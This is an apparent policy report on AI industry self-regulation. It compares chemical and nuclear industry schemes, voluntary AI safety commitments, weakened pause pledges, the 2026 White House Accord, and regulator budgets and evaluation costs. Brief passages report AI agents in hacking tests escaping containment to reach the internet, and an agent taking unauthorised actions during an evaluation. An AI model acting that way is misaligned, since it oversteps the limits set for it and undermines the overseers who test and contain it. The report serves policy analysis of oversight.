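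*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by the business scholars King and Lenox, tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. The test was possible because federal law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including years before the programme began. Only 130 to 160 of those firms were members at any one time, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

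King and Lenox weighted chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Large facilities and some branches of the industry naturally emit more, so for each year the researchers estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release, and they counted a facility as relatively dirty if it released more. They then compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members, allowing for differences in size, public visibility and other characteristics.

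Dirtier firms were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, but this was a weak test because few firms changed their status. King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care made its members better, though the evidence does not establish that it made them worse.

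The toxicity-weighted emissions of the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, and the rate of improvement rose after 1990. That acceleration came from firms outside Responsible Care, while members improved no faster than they had before the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to the non-members.

The study's statistical models explain only a small part of the variation in improvement, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox also did not measure accident prevention or emergency planning, which the codes covered. The National Commission, citing other research, judged the programme more favourably and credited pressure from leading executives on their less careful peers. King and Lenox's evidence on pollution is better, because they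 measured factory emissions, while the other research describes how the pressure worked.

Three problems discussed in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) probably explain what went wrong. Adverse selection occurs when poor performers join a scheme to hide among better companies. Moral hazard occurs when members enjoy the scheme's good name and then make less effort. Free riding occurs when a company benefits from the industry's improved reputation while others do the work. All three are easier when outsiders cannot tell members apart. King and Lenox concluded that a scheme probably needs penalties, and that "informed outsiders" should impose them.

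Frontier safety policies resemble the chemical codes in that each developer chooses its own thresholds and largely judges its own compliance. But outsiders know less about developers than they did about chemical companies. No law makes every developer report its incidents in a common format, as chemical plants had to report their emissions, so nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study for AI today.

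### How nuclear operators policed one another

The American nuclear industry did better at regulating itself. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry was already fragile. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) reports that utilities had ordered 237 nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978, and that they cancelled 97, at a cost of billions of dollars. In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects their plants.

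In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 history of INPO, Rees judged the scheme a surprising success. The operators were hostages in the sense that another accident at the worst-run plant could have finished the whole industry, so each company had a reason to care how the others behaved.

The National Commission studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked around 2010. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people studied the plant's data, spent two weeks on site and wrote a report. A third were permanent inspectors and the others were on loan from the industry, though never from the company under inspection. INPO paid its staff as much as the industry did, so it could hire people who knew how plants ran. The operators covered its budget, which was $99 million in 2010.

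INPO graded every site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and revealed everyone's grades. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown. The operators' mutual insurance company also charged lower premiums for plants with the best grades, and it would probably have withdrawn cover from any operator that left INPO.

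INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that could close a plant. It needed that backing to stop the reactors at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not respond adequately. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a plan for reopening it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, which helped to force out several top executives.

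Some admirers of INPO give it nearly all the credit. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, contrasts INPO's experienced inspectors with the NRC's "paperwork pushers" and points out that no law created INPO. He attributes its success to the Price-Anderson Act, under which all operators must contribute to the damages if an accident at one plant is bad enough, so each operator insures the others. But Price-Anderson is a federal law, so by Devanney's own account the government created the incentive that made self-policing work.

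It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the industry. The National Commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold improvement in collective radiation safety since the 1980s. But the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, and every operator belonged to INPO, so nobody could compare members with non-members. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has criticised some inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

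The results were worse where no regulator was ready to step in. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Like frontier developers, the banks had more expertise than their regulator and worked in a fast-moving field. After Bear Stearns and others misjudged the danger of their mortgage investments, the agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". That year, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. Federal officials had held back from regulating such waste and relied on the electricity companies' voluntary plan.

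### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

King and Lenox attribute the difference between the chemical and nuclear schemes to the small number of nuclear operators, the weak competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees had called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King adds that effective schemes often use third parties to check compliance and have a forum where members can revise the rules.

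| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | No: up to 160 members, and many more firms outside | Yes: 26 operators | Yes, but in rival countries |
| Shared losses after an accident | Reputation only | Reputation, insurance and damages | Reputation only |
| Weak competition | No | Yes | No |
| Expert outside inspection | No | Yes | Partly: mostly by invitation |
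| Penalties that hurt | No | Yes | Few: the accord binds only "morally" |
| Regulator ready to step in | Not to enforce the codes | Yes | In the EU since August 2026; no equivalent in the US |

Frontier AI has few developers, and having few companies helped the nuclear industry regulate itself. A bad enough accident could damage every AI developer's reputation, so each has some interest in its rivals' safety. But a smaller accident might benefit rivals, because if OpenAI has one, its customers can move to Anthropic or Google the same day. In the 1980s, American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies, so a nuclear operator in Georgia could not take customers from one in Pennsylvania.

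Developers would also find it hard to copy INPO's inspections. Nuclear operators could lend each other experts because they used a few well-known reactor designs and had little to hide from one another. An engineer on loan from Google to inspect OpenAI would see methods that OpenAI has spent billions of dollars developing. The National Commission reported similar worries about trade secrets in the oil industry. It still recommended an inspection body, but said the oil companies' lobbying organisation must not run it. AI models also change much faster than reactors, so an inspection every two years would miss several generations.

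Developers could supply some of the missing conditions themselves. They could set up a mutual insurance company, pay for a permanent inspectorate at industry salaries, and publish its grades. But they cannot exempt themselves from antitrust law, make Chinese rivals join, or give an inspector the power to shut down a competitor's model. The US government can force a model offline, as it showed in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic. Such an emergency order is a poor substitute for a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because it follows no published standard and does not specify what developers must do to avoid it.

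The record of other industries therefore supports limited self-regulation. Companies can do much of the inspecting, and may do it better than officials, if someone outside the industry can see the results and punish failure. The chemical industry and the investment banks provide no evidence that frontier developers would behave well without this oversight. The accord's outside evaluators could come to provide it, but only if someone has the power to act on what they find.

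### Whom does the public trust?

Opinion polls are relevant to the claim that the public should have a say, but they cannot show how well self-regulation would work. Respondents' answers also depend heavily on the choices pollsters offer.

The industry did best in a Fox News poll, reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), where it narrowly came first, although its lead over state governments and Congress was within the margin of error. That poll did not offer independent experts as a choice. When Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did, the experts came well ahead of the companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) compared the government with one developer, Anthropic, and found that most people had no opinion. Sargent and colleagues asked who should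 run advanced AI systems, not who should regulate them.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" was the most common answer; among those who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership |
| Balara | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11%, no regulation about 10% |
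| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, July 2026 | Whom they trust more to determine whether a model is safe | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
| Navigator Research | Americans, October 2026 | Which three entities they most trust to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none of those listed 17% |

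The Fox News poll is also the only one of the four from the months just before the incidents of 2026, so some of the difference may reflect a change in public opinion. The companies' October result is still strikingly weak, because respondents could name three choices and only about a fifth chose AI companies.

Americans agree much more about whether they want regulation at all. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Sixty-eight per cent chose "too little", as did 58% of Republicans, and 8% chose "too much". Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an August survey whose question included the main argument for light regulation, that it promotes innovation.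 Fifty-nine per cent still wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation.

Advocacy groups have found even larger majorities. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation. Seventy-eight per cent chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation. But few defenders of self-regulation want no rules at all, so this question does not test their position. Verasight came closer to testing it by asking about the rules AI companies propose for their own industry. Forty-three per cent thought these rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

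These opinions may not be strongly held. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last among 13 issues that respondents cared about. The group that commissioned the poll had no obvious reason to play the issue down, since its founder, Alex Bores, is a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. But Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who placed AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026.

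Distrust of the companies does not translate into trust in the government. In 2024, 62% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats then, but by February 2026 Democrats were the more sceptical party. Many Americans want somebody to regulate AI but doubt that their government can, which may be why independent experts ranked first when Navigator Research included them as an option.

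## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a developer to make. AI companies made three large sets of these promises to governments, in July 2023, May 2024 and September 2026, and several have made further promises in their own safety policies. They have kept many of them, mostly those that were easy to keep or suited their business. They have been less reliable about publishing safety documents on time, and the leading American developers have weakened their most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

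### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies made eight promises. They would test their models by trying to make them misbehave, partly with outsiders' help, and share what they learned about dangers with one another and with governments. They would guard unreleased model weights against theft and reward outsiders who found flaws. They would also develop ways to mark audio and images as AI-made, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

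Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* highlights that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The September text covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

No official had the job of checking whether the companies complied. Only the promise on public reporting obliged them to publish anything, so the public would learn of a breach of the others only through a leak, an incident or the company's own admission. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that broke a public promise. But it would first have to establish what the promise meant, and many of the promises were vague.

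In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. They looked for answers only in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

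The 16 signatories scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each got 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the only signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing confidential information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company convinced the researchers that it was helping citizens understand AI. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies got zero.

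A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise in private. Companies have a good reason to keep secret how they protect model weights, since the details could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that each question on weights was satisfied by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made audio and images, partly because those that make neither automatically got a full score. The other eight companies averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some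 child abuse.

The 53% is therefore the share of the promises for which the public could find evidence, and the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower. It is also weak evidence of whether the promises changed anything. Nearly every leading American developer had signed the White House commitments, so there were few non-signatories to compare them with, whereas King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories scored well partly because the commitments already matched their business practices.

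### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now called Z.ai). Four more companies joined later, including Nvidia.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below that point. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that point. The companies agreed to be open about how they carried out their frameworks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial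 information.

Compliance was easier to check than in 2023, because anyone could see whether a company had published a framework by the deadline, though outsiders could not tell whether the company then followed it. There was again no penalty for breaking the commitments, but a company that missed the deadline risked embarrassment at the summit.

Several companies missed the deadline. xAI published only a draft of its framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and released it in August. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai had still not published a framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one.

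*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of the frameworks that companies published on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have reached only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to say which abilities would make them pause. This seriously weakens a promise to stop, because without a defined stopping point a company cannot clearly break it. But the study graded only what companies wrote, and a company with a poor document may still behave carefully.

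### Late and missing system cards

Companies have also released models before publishing their safety results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its first report on the model, called a model card, 22 days later. Google said the release was "experimental". That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. In February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing its system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

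The delays matter because customers were using the models before outsiders could read about the dangers, though the delays don't prove that the companies had skipped their tests. Google and OpenAI could also argue that they had broken no promise, since each company decided for itself which releases were "experimental" or below the frontier. An outside body with the authority to classify releases would have removed this excuse.

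### How developers weakened their promises to stop

Before Seoul, Anthropic had already promised, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. In May 2025 it kept a less drastic commitment from that policy. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help somebody make a biological weapon, so it released the model with the stricter protections the policy prescribed. But about a week earlier it had narrowed those protections, so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights.

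In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Under its revised policy, RSP 3.0, the company would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The revision also committed the company to regular risk reports and outside reviews, and METR has since reviewed one of those reports.

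OpenAI had added a similar exception to its safety framework in April 2025. It reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, though it promised to announce any such change. The framework also called for OpenAI to stop developing any model with "critical" abilities, the most dangerous rating, until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities in one of its models. According to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, the Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed such dangers. Other staff may have taken over the work, so the report does not prove that OpenAI broke its framework. But outsiders then knew even less about who at the company would decide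 that a model had critical abilities.

OpenAI had already broken a more measurable promise. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers wrote that such changes by the four companies had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the companies have strengthened other parts of their policies. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its framework to models that manipulate people or resist control, and to risks from internal deployment. Meta now describes in more detail how it identifies risks, and pays outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

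These changes fit developers' incentives. Testing for another danger takes some staff time and computing power but doesn't lose a developer customers, while a pause could make it lose its lead over rivals. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all expressed support for the option of a slowdown or pause, but only if other leading developers, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None promised to go first, which is a reasonable response to competition. But the original promises offered little protection, because the companies changed them as they approached the point where they might have had to keep them.

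Developers sometimes hold a model back without a legal order. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few partners, and OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are evidence that companies will not release everything they can sell. But each company made the choice alone, and could have chosen differently without having to justify itself to any regulator.

### What the AI Safety Index can measure

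The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades developers about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. They used public material up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, which five of them completed. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and gave grades from A to F, which the institute averaged.

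Anthropic came first overall with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's B- was the best grade for safety frameworks, and no company did better than a D+ on plans to prevent a catastrophe from highly advanced AI.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute tracks changes over time, so it can notice when a company deletes a promise. It also asks companies about practices they have not published. But its grades depend more on judgement, and another panel might give different ones. The institute also has strong views of its own. Its chair, Max Tegmark, presented the results with a warning that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

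A larger weakness of the index, shared by every study that relies on company disclosures, is that it can't account for what companies leave out. The experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. Axios reported the results on 7 July 2026. The next day, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests reached the internet again, in the incident that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI staff had known about an earlier escape since late May, but the experts had no way to learn of it, so their ranking did not reflect the company's failure to contain the models it was testing.

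### The White House Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, was partly a response to such failures. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets of commitments, did not sign it, and neither did any Chinese developer.

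Under the Accord, each company should set up four layers of controls and audits. The original text included no dates, but on 3 December the six companies agreed to a timetable with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The table draws on the Accord's wording, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, and on the timetable in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

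| Layer | What the company should do | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; make sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal review team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
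| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The Accord has some advantages over the promises of 2023. It covers training, so a company can't wait until release to look for problems. Its clause on hacking addresses problems that had just occurred at three signatories. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the clause with test incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The board committee could also have helped at OpenAI, where even the leaders responsible for incidents did not know what other staff had seen.

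However, the text says only that companies "should implement" the layers, although The Free Press Journal described them as a mandate. It sets no level of risk at which a company has to stop and no penalty for ignoring any of the layers. Companies do not have to publish their auditors' findings or even report them to the government. The only publishing duty added by the December timetable is for each company to explain how it will introduce its internal controls (The News International, *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, 2026), so a company could still keep a damning audit secret.

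An auditor or a board member would therefore probably be the first to notice a breach, and both would report it inside the company. An auditor chosen by the developer may also not be independent enough. The government may eventually get its own source of information. At its first meeting, in October, the Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael, one of its vice-chairs, to set up ways of reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The task force also warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the Accord gives the task force no means of punishing such a failure.

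The companies could not have broken the timetable by early December, since none of the deadlines had passed. The dates will make some breaches visible. From 1 January, a journalist will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer will be informative. It will be much harder to find out whether the auditor saw anything important. Wang and colleagues had recommended that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report listing what they had done to keep it. If the Accord had included that rule, the first reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

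### From promise to law

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that these commitments should be judged partly by the laws that followed. The AI policy publication Transformer reported in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that several people told it the commitments were a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and gave policymakers a prototype to examine.

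The history of frontier safety policies suggests that voluntary commitments can make later regulation easier. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and the Seoul commitments spread the idea to companies in several countries. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 then both required developers to have one. Lawmakers could study real documents instead of inventing a format, and companies could not easily object that the task was impossible. California also made system cards a legal requirement. Since January 2026, developers have had to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, so a delay like Google's in 2025 could now be illegal.

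The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as European and American legal deadlines approached. The companies could have written these documents earlier, so the prospect of enforcement probably led to some improvements that their promises alone had not.

Voluntary commitments may also give politicians an excuse to delay. The companies that signed in 2023 intended to keep their promises until regulations covered the same issues. More than three years later, Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI, although *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills. The Accord likewise leaves legislation for later. It is hard to know whether Congress would have acted sooner without these promises, because it has struggled to regulate other technologies whose makers promised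 much less.

A law based on a company's promises can also have the same weaknesses as those promises. SB 53 lets a developer change the safety policy it must follow, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. Less than two months after the law took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

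## What do money, staff and expertise allow a regulator to do?

Even a law stricter than California's would need officials who can tell whether a company is obeying it. CAISI in Washington, AISI in London and the AI Office in Brussels are the main public bodies with staff for this work. All three are small. AISI has the largest published annual budget of the three, but it cannot compel a developer to do anything.

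### Budgets and staff

Congress gave CAISSI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "up to $10 million" for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISSI's current funding at $11 million and presents a request for $28 million for fiscal 2027. In November 2026, after fiscal 2027 had begun, an Associated Press story published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still gave the figure as $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

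AISI receives £66 million (roughly $89 million) per financial year, according to its *About* page. It started with £100 million, and the British government's 2025 spending plan gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The £240 million covers several years, so comparing it with CAISI's $10 million makes the gap look nearly four times as wide as it is.

The AI Office's funding is harder to compare. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from about September 2025, compares €46.5 million for the AI Office with AISI's initial funding, but doesn't give the period that the €46.5 million covers. More recent staff numbers come from DSIT (2026), the British ministry that contains AISI, and from Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A dash in the table means that none of these sources gives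 a figure.

| | CAISSI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Up to $10m in fiscal 2026 (Roll Call); $28m requested for 2027 (Gates and Szakal) | £66m, on a web page without a date (AISI) | — |
| Other sums | — | £240m over several years, from 2025 (Civil Service World) | €46.5m, period unclear, 2025 (Transformer) |
| Total staff | — | About 250 in August 2025 (Transformer) | More than 125 in September 2025 (Transformer) |
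| Technical staff | — | More than 100 in 2026 (DSIT) | 36 people in the evaluation unit in July 2026, not all necessarily technical (Stan) |
| Pay | — | Above usual civil service rates, 2025 (Transformer) | $55,000 to $120,000 in job advertisements, 2025 (Transformer) |
| Computing power | — | Priority access to public computers worth over £1.5bn, no date (AISI) | — |

AISI shares the computers in the last row with other researchers, so the £1.5 billion is not part of its budget. The two bodies' staff also do different jobs. AISI's scientists can spend their time on research and testing, while the AI Office has more than 100 legal responsibilities. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A 36-person evaluation unit has little more than one person per signatory, although most signatories do not build frontier models.

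### How AI compares with reactors, aircraft and drugs

Older safety regulators have far more money than CAISI. In fiscal 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a budget of about $940 million and employed nearly 3,000 people. The Federal Aviation Administration spent about $1.7 billion on its safety branch, excluding air traffic control, and the Food and Drug Administration spent more than $2 billion on regulating medicines for people. CAISI's budget is about 1% of the nuclear regulator's and about a tenth of the $99 million that INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspectorate, spent in 2010.

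These regulators have many more things to check than an AI regulator would. The United States has 94 working power reactors, more than 200,000 civil aircraft and thousands of approved drugs, but only about five companies at the frontier of AI. The nuclear regulator's whole budget, divided by the number of reactors, comes to $10 million each. CAISI has about $2 million for each frontier developer. Spending $10 million per developer would take $50 million a year, which is less than AISI already gets.

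That sum is probably too low. An inspector can use the same knowledge of a reactor for years because its design changes little over decades of operation, but an AI developer may replace its best model within months. An agency also needs biologists, hacking specialists and secure computers however few developers it examines. But it does not need thousands of inspectors spread across a continent, so the FDA's payroll is not a suitable target either.

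CAISSI also spends its money differently from the established regulators. ABC News gives the example of the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISSI sets no binding standards and has stopped publishing its research.

Developers spend far more than public overseers. Microsoft's accounts implied that OpenAI lost around $10 billion in one quarter of 2025, about a thousand times CAISI's annual budget. Developers spend most of their money on building models and serving customers, which an overseer does not have to do. The gap is more worrying for staff and computing power, because the agency has to compete for them with the companies it examines.

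### Why cheap tests can mislead

Testers limit how much work an AI agent may do on each task, usually by capping the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it can read and write. A low cap saves money, but in July 2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that such a cap can make a model look much weaker than it is.

AISI measured the longest hacking tasks that AI models could complete 80% of the time, judging length by how long a skilled person would need. The best models managed tasks of about 2 hours when capped at 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. A regulator that required extra safeguards for models that could reliably complete eight-hour hacking tasks would therefore exempt these models if it ran only the cheaper test, with the 2.5-million-token cap.

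The error also distorts the trend, because newer models make better use of a large token allowance. Among models released over the previous year, progress looked about 60% faster with an allowance of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An agency that relied on tests with small allowances would underestimate the models' capabilities and overestimate how long it had to act.

A low token cap hinders agents most on long tasks, which require more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person one minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into one of AISI's simulated networks, and no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

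Spending more on a test does not always improve a model's results. On a set of medical questions, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within the usual allowance. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that models did better on cyberattack tasks when more money was spent, but the best score on defence tasks came from a model that used less money and fewer tokens than some of its rivals. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it fails. An agency on a tight budget could therefore reserve its long tests for hacking and programming. It could also use a free tool published by AISI to stop a test once the result is precise enough.

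### What could $10 million buy?

A single attempt by an AI model at a hacking task is cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, an attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. The total cost grows because testers need many tasks, and several attempts at each, to distinguish ability from luck.

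The example below is a rough estimate for one thorough evaluation of one model's hacking abilities. The number of short tasks and their price match AISI's work. The price for long tasks assumes that AISI's most expensive attempts used all 50 million tokens allowed, which gives $1.20 per million tokens. All other figures are illustrative assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 78 tasks, 10 attempts at each, $10 per attempt | $7,800 |
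| Long tasks | 20 tasks, 5 attempts at each, a billion tokens per attempt | $120,000 |
| Second version of the model | The same tests with the safeguards removed | $127,800 |
| Staff | 10 specialists for two months, at $300,000 a year each including overheads | $500,000 |
| Total | | $755,600 |

An agency also has to pay for management, research, security and the design of new tests. If these take half of a $10 million budget, the remaining $5 million pays for six evaluations a year. With a $28 million budget, the agency could afford 18. These evaluations cover only hacking, though. If tests for biological weapons and for loss of control each cost the same, the $10 million budget would pay for complete evaluations of two models a year, while five developers may each release several in that time.

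Staff make up about two-thirds of the cost. Even if developers supplied all the computing for free, the agency could do only ten hacking evaluations. Computing would become the main cost if models became able to take on much longer projects. At ten billion tokens per attempt on the long tasks, one evaluation would cost about $2.9 million, and the agency could afford just one a year. Falling prices per token would offset some of this increase.

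The estimate leaves out laboratory work, which a serious biological test may need, and any damage from a test that goes wrong. In October 2026 AISI described security changes to its tests, after an agent took unauthorised actions during a routine hacking evaluation.

### Hiring people who could work for a developer

The AI Office's advertised salaries would be good pay in most European professions, but Transformer reports that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and that a few have received hundreds of millions. Ten people paid $1 million each would use up CAISSI's whole budget.

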